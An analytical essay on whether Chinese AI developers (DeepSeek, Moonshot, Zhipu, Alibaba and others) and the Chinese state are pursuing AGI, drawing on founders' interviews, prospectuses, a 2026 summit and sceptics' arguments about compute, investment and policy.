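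ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour conversation, and that Liang doesn't sound like someone racing against time. The silence about danger is as striking as it was in Wu's speeches, given that the plan is for AI to build its own successors, though investors may not have asked about the dangers.

### The gap with the United States

In the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best in the world because of weaker model designs and training methods. Less efficient use of data might double that to four times as much. But he thought China's deeper problem was a lack of confidence and of experience in organising talented people. He said the country did not lack capital.

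By May 2026, he attributed all the differences between Chinese and American AI in talent, models and applications to computing power, as quoted by Yicai's Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. American export controls limited the supply of chips, and China also invested less capital than the United States. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series processors, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

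Liang said that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token), while China's most advanced models had tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding on compute. According to the transcript, training one would take about 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips, and Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000.

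Zhang reports that Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and said it got comparable results with about one-twentieth of their compute. In the transcript, Liang gives several figures for the lag, from six months to two years, so it is at best a rough estimate. The one-twentieth figure is also less impressive than it looks, because matching a result usually takes less compute a year or more later, when others have shown that it is possible and often how to do it. Liang hoped to cut the lag to between three and six months. He thought DeepSeek might overtake the Americans in a few chosen areas, but said that overtaking them in every area was unrealistic while they had so much more compute.

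### Restraint, revenue and outside money

*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) highlights Liang's talk of restraint, which is unusual in a technology founder. In the leaked transcript, Liang tells investors that if AI comes to account for 20% of the economy, a company that wants 5% of the economy for itself will lose to one that would accept 1%, which will in turn lose to one that would accept 0.1%. This undercutting stops when the share is too small for a company to survive on. DeepSeek therefore aims for a "reasonable profit", and Liang believes that this restraint makes it more likely to achieve AGI.

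The first part of this is ordinary price competition. The link to AGI is less direct. Liang says restraint gives his researchers a purpose they care about, keeps products from distracting them, and avoids making enemies of other companies.

The profit Liang considers reasonable is fairly large. DeepSeek prices access to its models to recover the cost of new hardware in ten months, and he estimates that this brings in about six times that cost over the hardware's life. One investor said during the meeting that the profit was too high. ChinaTalk cites a February 2025 analysis in which DeepSeek put the margin on its R1 model at 545%. In 2024, Liang had said that V2 was priced only slightly above cost.

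His position on outside money also changed, but less than some reports imply. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* describes the 2026 funding round as the reversal of a years-long strategy of rejecting external capital, but Liang told 于 in 2023 that he was already talking to possible funders. He found it hard to raise money for research because venture capitalists wanted products quickly and a way to sell their stakes. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that money had never been its problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. By 2026 investors were willing to back the company even though Liang told them that research would come first.

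According to the transcript, Liang wanted the money for chips and for keeping his staff. He said he would happily spend all of it on chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price. He called the stability of his team the one interest DeepSeek cannot give up, and said that staff share options had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving.

The Information (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek was also planning ways to bring in more money, and The Decoder says the company was working on "Deepseek Code", a possible competitor to Anthropic's Claude Code. In 2024 Liang had preferred to leave applications to others. He still calls revenue a by-product of work on AGI. A coding tool fits that description quite well because DeepSeek's researchers can use it to build the next model, though it is also one of the easiest kinds of AI to sell.

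He told investors that business customers might bring in a few hundred million dollars in 2026, and that a billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. If technical progress stopped, he said, the company could focus entirely on selling access to its existing models, and that would be enough to support a stock-market listing.

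## What Moonshot, Zhipu and other developers have said

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, thinks a company that neglects its users may never reach AGI, whereas Liang Wenfeng treats products as a possible distraction from it. Yang explained his view in a February 2024 interview with the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Moonshot was then about a year old and best known for Kimi, a chatbot that could read very long documents.

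### Moonshot and the data cable

The interviewers asked Yang whether an AI company should present itself as pursuing AGI or as building a "super app". He replied that AGI and products were both goals, and that neither was a means to the other. He wanted Moonshot to combine OpenAI's technological idealism with the business philosophy of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Yang's argument was mostly about data. He said nearly all successful internet products had improved by learning from their users. Language models did not yet work that way, because they were improving mainly through scale and each new model made the user data collected for the last one less useful. He expected this to change eventually, which would give a company with many users the best material for improving its models, including data on what people prefer, which he called scarce but indispensable.

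Yang divided the technology of AGI into three levels. The bottom level consisted of next-token prediction and scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add compute, data and parameters. OpenAI led here because it had invested early. The second level consisted of two unsolved problems. One was finding a general way to represent the world, since existing models could take in a book but not a three-dimensional scene or everything on a hard drive. The other was getting a model to improve without more data from people. Progress on both would make the third level possible, which included multi-step planning and the abilities of agents.

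Yang compared AI to a black box with a power cable and a data cable. Because people had written only a limited amount of text, he said, the next generation of AI had to "unplug the data cable" and keep getting more intelligent on electricity alone, by generating its own training data. He thought that by 2026 a developer might use ten times as many chips to generate this data, in the form of problems and solutions, as to train on it. He expected models at the level of GPT-6 and beyond to evolve on their own, which was one reason he thought AGI would not take many people to build.

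Yang said that this worked best for constrained problems such as mathematics and code, and that nobody had a complete solution for general problems. The same limit applies to Wu's and Liang's plans.

He also called long context crucial to AGI, and described the history of language models as a series of increases in context length, from about five words in an early system called word2vec to hundreds of thousands of tokens in 2024. With a billion tokens, he said, today's problems would no longer be problems. A billion tokens is several thousand books. A context that long offers another answer to Liang's example of the new employee, because the AI could keep a full record of its first two months in context instead of changing its weights as it learned. It is unclear whether rereading that record would work as well as updating the weights.

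Yang estimated that AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at several tens of millions, and thought AGI would require scaling up by two to three orders of magnitude. If GPT-4 cost $50 million, that gives a range of $5 billion to $50 billion. He did not expect investors to pay this all at once. The business would have to earn money for the next round of development, which is another reason he refused to treat products as secondary.

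His forecasts of Moonshot's progress deserve some caution. He was "quite confident" that the company could train a model with 10²⁶ operations within a year, but by Luong's figures, the leading Chinese model of 2025 used less than a sixth of that.

Yang thought the top companies might dominate for five years, but that in 50 years AGI would be a commodity like electricity. He also said AGI would be "inherently global". Both remarks count against the idea that Moonshot is racing.

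The interviewers asked what AGI would do to society. Yang predicted large gains in productivity, with applications that had the equivalent of a million programmers behind them, and thought fewer people might work purely for money. He did not mention any dangers in his answer. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that finding the right data could solve alignment, the problem of getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

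At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in March 2026, Yang described a stage of training in which AI leads the research. In 2024 he had mainly wanted the model to produce its own data. Leading the research is a bigger job because it also involves deciding which experiments are worth running.

### What Zhipu told investors

Zhipu described its pursuit of AGI in the documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. It told prospective investors that it had been founded in 2019 on "the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence". It said that teaching machines to think like humans would require AI to have three human faculties (deep thinking, cognition and the use of tools), and it had a line of products for each.

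Zhipu also warned investors in its prospectus that AGI was at an early stage, with "substantial uncertainties in the future realization of AGI". Prospectuses routinely include warnings, so this is weak evidence that Zhipu's managers had doubts. It is better evidence that AGI was part of what Zhipu was selling, since a company has little need to warn investors about a goal they are not paying for.

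Zhipu's financial case, however, did not depend on reaching AGI. In 2024 the company lost 2.96 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million, and spent seven times its revenue on research and development. It planned to become profitable by winning more customers and running more efficiently. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy Zhipu hired to describe the industry, expected the Chinese market for large language models to reach 101 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in 2030. That is far too small to include the kind of AGI in Wu's argument from wages, even after competition had cut its price.

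Zhipu sold 37.42 million new shares in its Hong Kong IPO at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Trading began on 8 January 2026. Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026) reports that Zhipu had assigned 70% of the HK$4.3 billion it raised to research on large models. By June it was planning a second listing, in Shanghai. The Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* puts the target at 15 billion yuan, with 80% for general-purpose foundation models. In July, Zhipu offered shares in a placing at about 14 times the IPO price, and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) lists research and development among the uses of the money.

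Descriptions of Zhipu's listing can imply different goals depending on the translation. Cyberport, a technology park owned by the Hong Kong government, called Zhipu the first listed company whose core business was foundation models for 通用人工智能, and added "AGI" in brackets. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) makes the same claim in English, but with the wording "general-purpose artificial intelligence foundation models". The first version suggests that Zhipu was in business to build human-level AI, while the second suggests that it sold models with many uses, which it already did. In its own English documents, Zhipu used "AGI" for its purpose and "general-purpose large models" for its products.

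By March 2026, Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas, had published a formula in its 2025 results that defined "AGI Commercial Value" as the upper bound of intelligence multiplied by the scale of token consumption. If its models stayed the same and customers used twice as many tokens, the value would double. The formula has no threshold for achieving AGI, so AGI becomes something the company can sell more of every quarter. Zhipu gave no unit for intelligence. Multiplication probably also describes the market poorly, since a thousand mediocre answers to a hard engineering problem may be worth less than one good one.

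### The AGI-Next summit

Two days after the listing, on 10 January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, brought together Yang, Lin Junyang (then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen) and Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent. DeepSeek sent nobody. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half the transcript.

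Tang, whose company had just gone public, said that Chinese developers felt good about releasing open models, but that the gap with the United States might still be widening because most American models were closed. He also listed human abilities that models lacked. People combine sight, sound and touch into a single perception, have working and long-term memory, keep learning, and reflect on themselves. Tang thought it possible that models would one day be self-aware, though he knew that many in the room disagreed.

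Several speakers agreed that memory and learning were the main gap, but disagreed about how large it was. Lin said that Qwen's attempts at memory were often disappointing. The model could recall what a user had done before, but calling someone by name every time "doesn't actually make you seem very smart". He expected a real advance to take at least another year. Tang was sure that 2026 would bring a new paradigm, possibly in continual learning or memory. He reasoned that developers were spending so much on scaling, for such small improvements, that they had a strong incentive to find something more efficient, and that Chinese universities finally had enough chips to join the search. Liang was still looking for such a method in May.

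Yao thought models were already learning by themselves. He said that Cursor, an AI coding tool, retrained its models every few hours on fresh user data, and that Claude had written 95% of the code for Anthropic's own Claude project. He expected change to be gradual. Yao and Liang disagree partly because they define learning differently. Yao counts frequent retraining as learning, while Liang wants a model that retains what it has picked up on the job. Yao also said that nobody had worked out what success would look like. He asked what a self-learning system announced in 2027 would have to do to convince people. It might make a lot of money by trading, or solve a scientific problem that nobody had been able to solve.

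Lin wanted AI to act in the physical world. Agents mostly worked with files and software, but a scientist has to run experiments, and he hoped that AI would eventually direct robots to do this. Tang's order was different. A model that could see and hear properly would first be able to complete long tasks on phones and computers, and would then have "achieved an occupation", before it could enter the physical world. This order, with robots last, is closer to Liang's than to Wu's.

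Yang's talk was largely technical. To make agents more capable, he wanted models that learned more from each token and handled longer contexts. Moonshot had doubled how much its models learned from each token by using a new training method, and its K2 model could make two or three hundred tool calls in a row. He also said that intelligence, unlike electricity, is not interchangeable, because two models' tokens differ in quality, and that future models would need more "taste". In 2024 he had compared AGI to electricity himself, but he was talking about a time 50 years away, whereas differences in token quality matter a great deal to a company selling models in 2026.

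Yang then quoted a conversation with Kimi about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. By quoting this, Yang at least acknowledged that there is something to fear, which Wu did not do in his speeches or Liang in his leaked remarks. But the argument is weak, because someone who fears that AGI could end human civilisation will not be reassured to hear that stopping would limit it. It is also unclear how much weight to give an AI's opinion on whether to build more AI.

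In the closing speech, Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua, addressed the fear more directly, saying that people wanted AI to do ever more complex work but worried that it would surpass them and become an independent subject. He doubted that machines should simply align with humans, whom he considered greedy and deceptive, and thought that governing researchers and users mattered more than governing machines. He said that company leaders might not need to think as far ahead as the arrival of conscious machines, but that they did have to consider alignment and governance.

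### The odds of a Chinese lead

The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this "a dangerous question" and, when pressed, said 20%, which he considered very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute. He said American companies put a huge amount of it into research on next-generation models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve existing customers.

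Yao thought the chances were "quite high". He said Chinese teams very quickly reproduced what others had shown to be possible and often improved on it, as they had with electric cars. China would still need to make advanced chips, which depends on lithography machines it can't yet build, and to find business customers willing to pay for good software. It would also need more people prepared to work on problems that might have no solution. Yet when Li asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao chose OpenAI. The two answers are compatible if a company can lead the industry by developing other people's discoveries better than they do. Liang wants China to stop relying on foreign inventions, so a lead of this kind would fall short of his goal.

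Tang gave no number. He accepted there was a gap in research, especially in company laboratories, and placed his hopes in younger researchers willing to take risks. He thought the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for original work. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, also on the panel, expected AI to repeat the history of the internet, which began in America before China caught up and produced applications such as WeChat.

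The panellists sound as if they want to win, but in ChinaTalk's translation none of them argues that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. Anyone who believed that would find Lin's 20% figure alarming. He gave it with good humour, and said that being poor might force his team to be inventive.

### The doubters, and the companies in between

Some leading figures in Chinese AI have been much less enthusiastic about AGI. Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, told the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. He defined it as AI as smart as a human and said that the best models were far from that. He also said he worried that the technology was improving too slowly. That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he urged the industry to build more applications, saying that foundation models were worthless without them.

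In early 2025 the investor Kai-Fu Lee said that his start-up, 01.AI, would stop trying to train the largest models, which he thought only big technology companies could afford. It turned to selling AI systems to businesses. Because Lee based the decision on cost, it is little evidence of whether he thinks AGI is possible or worth having.

Tencent, which owns WeChat, has a weaker commercial reason than Zhipu to want AGI. Yao described it as fundamentally a consumer-products company, and said that most people don't need very strong AI most of the time. ChatGPT had become better at abstract mathematics over the previous year, but few users could notice the difference, and most people in China treated such products as an improved search engine. Yao saw more value in stronger models for business customers, and gave the example of a worker with ten tasks a day. A strong model gets eight or nine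 right and a weaker one five or six, but the worker doesn't know which five or six, so has to check them all. This explains why some Americans pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly weaker one costs $20 or $50. It also suggests that Zhipu's formula undervalues intelligence, because a modest gain in reliability can save a worker far more time than the extra correct tasks alone would.

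By this reasoning, a developer that sells to programmers and businesses should care more about reaching AGI than one that sells to the public. ByteDance doesn't quite fit this pattern. It has one of China's most popular chatbots, Doubao, but in January 2025 it set up Seed Edge, a programme for long-term research towards AGI. Yao had long been interested in more than search engines. When he presented his research in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, he named autonomous learning on his first slide as the most important aspect of superintelligence.

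The Shanghai start-up MiniMax, which makes text, video, speech and music models, said in its draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing that it wanted AI to perform "the full range of human intellectual tasks". That is a demanding definition of AGI, though the sentence doesn't use the term. A company profile carried by Caproasia does use it, calling MiniMax a "leading global Artificial General Intelligence technology company" that is advancing "towards AGI". MiniMax's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", is not specific to AGI.

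### One term, several tests

The developers' definitions of AGI conflict over an agent that could do 85% of what people can do but forgot each job as soon as it was finished. It would meet the 80% threshold Wu set in February 2025, but not Liang's requirement that AGI at least be able to learn continually. MiniMax's standard is the full range of intellectual tasks, so the agent would fall short if any of the missing 15% was mental work. Robin Li's standard is whether the agent is as smart as a person, which might be hard to judge.

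Yang gave no threshold in the 2024 interview. He cared about whether a system could keep improving without data from people, which an agent might be unable to do even if it could do most human work. The closest Tang came to a threshold was an AI that could do all the work of an occupation. He used "superintelligence" more loosely than Wu does, for a machine that combined computation, programming and search to exceed people "in certain areas". Computers had already exceeded people at chess in the 1990s.

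Lin offered the most practical test. He said that what people call AGI is really about the long tail, the many unusual problems that each affect only a few people. An AI passes the test when it solves a problem for someone who has looked everywhere for help and found none. An agent could pass for one user and fail for another, so AGI would not arrive on a single day. Zhipu's formula would not give an arrival date either, since it produces a number that can rise or fall with each set of accounts.

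## The case that China is not racing to AGI

Most well-known statements of this view predate Wu's superintelligence speech of 24 September 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke published theirs in The Wire China ten days earlier. ChinaTalk's debate dates from early 2025, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-wrote a New York Times op-ed on the subject that August. Kyle Chan has made the case repeatedly since the speech. He has said much the same about the government each time, but his account of the companies has varied.

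### What the leadership wants

After ChatGPT's release, most of China's influential policy advisers still did not think AGI was imminent, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. They saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a target, and it was unclear whether they considered it desirable. They wanted AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

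The article's best evidence is that the government pushed harder for AI adoption, through AI Plus, after Chinese models improved. By the article's account, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched the Western frontier in 2024. A leadership that wanted AGI could have invested heavily in those laboratories instead.

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) suggests why officials might respond this way. They are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI, and they don't assume that the first country to reach it will keep its lead. They also think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which improves many industries over a long period. Chan points out that countries competed to make the most of the internet, and that nobody "won" it.

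Officials could change their minds about the technology fairly quickly if AI kept improving. Opinion has already shifted once, though in the other direction. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reports that some delegates to China's annual political meetings cheered for an AGI "moonshot" one year, but most saw AGI as a distant goal the next. The comparison of AI with the internet is probably harder to change, since AI Plus closely resembles Internet Plus, a Chinese programme from 2015.

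More recent interviews still support the claim about the state. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), a journalist's interviews with a dozen specialists, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Americans fit every development in AI into a story about AGI, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. But Sheehan also called AI "far and away the technology they care the most about". In early 2025, ChinaTalk had concluded that AI was one priority among many. If both were right at the time, AI has become more important to the leadership without AGI becoming its goal.

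### A race between American companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that many Americans think China's leaders are pursuing AGI because American companies use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby for what they want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea through the Biden administration, where influential people came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it first permanent dominance.

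Anyone who holds those three beliefs needs very little evidence about China to see it as a threat. If a lead of a few months could decide everything, even a rival that is hardly trying is dangerous. This helps explain why the idea of a race became so popular in Washington before anyone had shown that Beijing was racing.

A company that wants cheaper electricity has a reason to warn about Chinese AGI whether or not China is building it, so the warning is poor evidence either way. The company's motive matters for deciding how far to trust it, but doesn't show that the warning is false. Only evidence from China can settle what China is doing.

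The Wire China article's headline says that China isn't racing to AGI "but U.S. companies are", which compares a country with a group of companies. It would be fairer to compare Washington with Beijing, or OpenAI with DeepSeek. R. David Edelman, a former adviser to President Obama, made a comparison like the headline's on a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass, 2026). He said that American laboratories were "chasing the prize", while the Chinese government, working with Chinese laboratories, was chasing applications.

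Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that recent models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had set the world standard for open models, and they expect the government to keep supporting openness. They don't mention that the heads of all three companies had said they were pursuing AGI. They could not have known what Wu would say ten days later, but his earnings call was already almost seven months old, and Liang's "destination" remark was more than a year old. Their article supports the state claim and, less strongly, the race claim, but it leaves out the main evidence against the general claim.

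### Using the AI that already exists

Schmidt and his co-author, Selina Xu, mainly criticise Silicon Valley. In extracts quoted in New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025), they warn that America's fixation on AGI could let China get ahead. They say China is "far less concerned" with surpassing human intelligence and cares more about using the AI it already has. They describe Chinese companies putting AI into hospitals, electric cars, home appliances and the WeChat app, and villages holding competitions for farmers to improve AI tools for the harvest.

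This version of the general claim is comparative and cautious, since "far less concerned" leaves room for some concern. One of their examples has become less convincing. They cite Quark, an AI assistant that had become China's most downloaded partly because of its medical abilities, as a sign of the country's practical outlook. But Quark belongs to Alibaba, whose chief executive described the path to superintelligence on stage five weeks after the op-ed appeared.

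Schmidt himself spoke somewhat differently that September. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025), published the day after Wu's speech, reports him saying that American chip restrictions had slowed China's AGI ambitions, though he still thought China was better at applying AI. His remark implies that China had AGI ambitions, so it fits the op-ed only if "far less concerned" partly meant "less able".

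Jack Shanahan, a three-star general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, made a similar argument in an op-ed. It seems to date from about the same time, since CSET replied to both pieces together and called them recent. According to CSET, both faulted the United States for focusing narrowly on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society. CSET agreed but objected that China was also pursuing AGI. Applying existing AI widely doesn't rule that out, since a large country can easily do both.

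Chan's March 2026 Brookings commentary has the most detailed account of what Chinese companies might be doing instead of racing to AGI. He argues that they are competing over efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

One of Chan's examples of efficiency is quantisation, which means storing a model's weights less precisely. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, but only 50 at 4 bits. Moonshot has found a way to use 4-bit weights during training, rather than just compressing a finished model. Chan also cites DeepSeek's V3.2, which came close to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning while probably using far less compute. He accepts that some of this may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one, but doubts that it explains most of the result.

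On adoption, he notes that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. His examples of physical integration include robotaxis, delivery drones and a smartphone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate other apps by itself.

These achievements are weak evidence about whether the companies are pursuing AGI, because the same activities appear in their plans for reaching it. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek had to get more out of each chip because it wanted AGI. Wu thinks AI needs raw data from the physical world before it can surpass people, and robots and cars would supply some of that data. A company with no interest in AGI and a company that wanted it but was short of chips might both spend the year making their models cheaper to run.

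Chan partly acknowledges this. He writes that China's approach is driven by necessity as well as policy, since chip controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American spending on compute. These constraints help explain the companies' approach but are little evidence of their long-term goals.

### What a race would look like

The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate considers what a race to AGI would require and finds no central AGI project, no concentration of compute and not much investment.

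"Nobody in Zhongnanhai is feeling the AGI," the sceptic says, referring to the leadership's compound in Beijing. China had announced an AI "megaproject", but spent only about $300 million on it, split among dozens of small research projects. No one in the country was building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were. The Bank of China had promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that money was for everything from robots to new materials. Companies also needed the state's permission to release chatbots. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for a licence to release it to the public.

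The absence of this kind of evidence means much only if a country racing to AGI would have produced it and could not have hidden it. A national AGI project meets that test reasonably well, because it would need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and officials would have to take both from other users. Chan also sensibly argues in his February essay that if Beijing wanted to conceal a sprint to AGI, it would probably tell the founders of the country's best-known AI companies to stop talking about AGI in public.

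The size of the clusters is harder to interpret. ChinaTalk's believer says China would build bigger ones if it had the chips. The sceptic replies that China was adding more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several huge clusters, but had left them "smeared like peanut butter on a bagel". The sceptic attributes this to a lack of belief in AGI rather than a lack of chips.

That is a good argument about the government, which could have tried to pool the chips and did not, but a poor one about DeepSeek or Moonshot, because a start-up can't requisition a provincial data centre. Liang's complaint to investors about DeepSeek's shortage of chips also counts against applying the argument to DeepSeek.

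By late 2026, China still had no central AGI project. It does have state-run institutes devoted to AGI, including one in Beijing led by Song-Chun Zhu, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles. But in February 2026 Chan saw no sign that Beijing was taking over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The government's planned national computing network was a long-term attempt to make better use of scattered facilities. Compute also remained short, and Thompson's September article still puts China significantly behind the United States in chips and data centres.

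Later events have weakened the point about investment most. When ChinaTalk published the debate, none of the major Chinese start-ups that had raised outside money was worth more than $3.3 billion. In July 2026, Zhipu sold new shares at about 14 times the price of its January listing, which valued it at around $90 billion. Investors were also competing to fund DeepSeek after Liang had told them that research would come before profit. American companies still spend far more, so the sceptic could fairly say that Chinese investment is small by comparison, but could no longer say that Chinese investors won't back a company aiming at AGI.

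Chan proposed three signs that would show Beijing had joined a race: importing as many advanced chips as it could, centralising compute, and stopping companies from publishing their best models. None had appeared when he wrote. Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, even though the country's AI developers were short of compute. A government that expected AGI within two years would be unlikely to do this, but one that expected a 15-year contest might well do it and still want AGI. The limits are therefore better evidence that Beijing is not in a hurry than that it does not want AGI.

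The evidence from open models has since become less clear. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, says Chinese authorities had reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to some of their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The talks may not lead to restrictions, and the government might want them for security or commercial reasons unrelated to AGI. But this is one of the changes Chan said to watch for, and it came within months of his essay.

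### How many exceptions?

Sceptics have mostly treated the founders' statements as unusual. ChinaTalk's sceptic agrees that "some start-ups are certainly ambitious", but points to Baidu's doubts about AGI and 01.AI's retreat from training large models. Chan writes in a Brookings commentary that AGI is less discussed in China as a turning point in history, "with some exceptions, such as" Liang and Wu.

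Chan's pieces differ on the number of exceptions. In his February essay, published less than a month before the commentary, Chan wrote that many of China's top AI leaders talked openly and "quite frequently" about pursuing AGI. He named the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had said that the company was founded to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. Yang Zhilin had said that he named Moonshot after its mission to reach AGI.

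The two pieces may not contradict each other. Someone can talk about AGI often without regarding it as a turning point in history, and Chan may have meant that only Liang and Wu see it as one. But Liang is an odd choice, because he told investors two months later that progress towards AGI would have no critical point. The commentary does not list Yang, who called AGI the only thing worth doing for ten years and sounds much more like someone who expects a turning point.

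The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems in September. Chan's five companies, ByteDance and Tencent are obvious candidates. ByteDance has an AGI research programme. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, wants to build AGI, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a repost of a news story. These two are partial cases, because a research programme and a senior employee's goal are weaker evidence than a founder's stated mission. Baidu would be an eighth company. Its founder, Robin Li, is the clearest doubter, but even he was only forecasting that AGI would take until at least 2034, not refusing to build it.

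Taken strictly, the general claim is disproved by a single exception. If it covers only most leading developers, it could still be true with two exceptions out of eight, but not with five, and Chan's own essay had already named five.

The claim could still be true of the Chinese AI industry as a whole, because five exceptions hardly matter among thousands of companies that only want to sell better air conditioners or hospital scheduling systems. But most American companies that use AI aren't trying to build AGI either. By that standard, the United States isn't pursuing AGI, and the two countries don't differ in this respect.

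Chan gave a better answer in the June 2026 podcast with Hass, where he said that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In his view, some founders talk about AGI "to some extent", but it is not the overriding goal for most of them. This argument is about how much founders want AGI rather than how many of them want it, so finding more founders who want it would not refute it. It is plausible for a company like Alibaba, where Lin Junyang said in January that serving existing customers took up most of the compute. It looks wrong for DeepSeek, since Liang had told investors, according to reports from May, that the company had no interest in anything except making its models more intelligent.

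ChinaTalk defined being "AGI-pilled" as believing that AI able to surpass people at essentially all mental work is likely within years, not decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment. A founder who sincerely aims at AGI but expects it in 2050 wouldn't meet that definition. Chan wrote in February that Chinese technology leaders don't give the very short timelines that Americans do. That is probably true of most of them, though Liang's estimate in 2024 was two, five or ten years.

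Specialists have become less certain since then. Thompson wrote in September 2026 that the old certainty that China was not AGI-pilled "is weakening", citing Liang's leaked remarks and a growing number of Chinese papers on AI that could direct its own improvement. One of his interviewees, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, thought Chinese firms took AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believed. Chorzempa called himself an outlier, which suggests that scepticism about the companies was still the usual view.

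Two months later, the LessWrong contributor jacquesthibs (2026) wrote in *Trump on superintelligence* that Chinese AI companies seemed to be becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", or might have been for some time. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's Yao called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The distinction might fit founders who expect AI to match people and have thought less about what comes after, but it doesn't fit Wu, who had named superintelligence as the end goal more than a year earlier.

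## The case that the state and the companies pursue AGI together

A week after Wu's speech on superintelligence, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), which called AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's technology planners. On this view, the state and the companies are working on the same project, and the sceptics have mistaken one part of it, the adoption of existing AI, for the whole.

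### From "frontier" to AGI

Johnson infers that Party leaders include AGI whenever they talk about the "frontier" of AI, because the State Council's 2017 AI plan listed the theory of general AI among its research topics. Xi Jinping urged scientists in 2018 to venture into the uncharted zones of that frontier, and told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should win the advantage in AI. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, but thinks the speech presupposed the idea.

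Local governments did use the term AGI. Beijing helped set up an AGI institute in 2020 and published measures to promote AGI in 2023. Anhui province adopted a three-year AGI plan, and Shanghai named five branches of AGI research in April 2025. Johnson treats these local efforts as pilots for a national policy, which he identifies as AI Plus. Because AI Plus relies on foundation models and agents, he says the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark".

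He then explains why a government that wants AGI would put so much effort into adoption. Useful AI brings growth and makes the Party more popular, while frontier research gives China technology that no foreign government can cut off, and each supports the other. If he is right, the hospital assistants and farming tools that Schmidt and Xu describe are not evidence that the government lacks interest in AGI.

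The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and then expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Johnson takes Wu's speech and DeepSeek's R1 as signs that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable and necessary.

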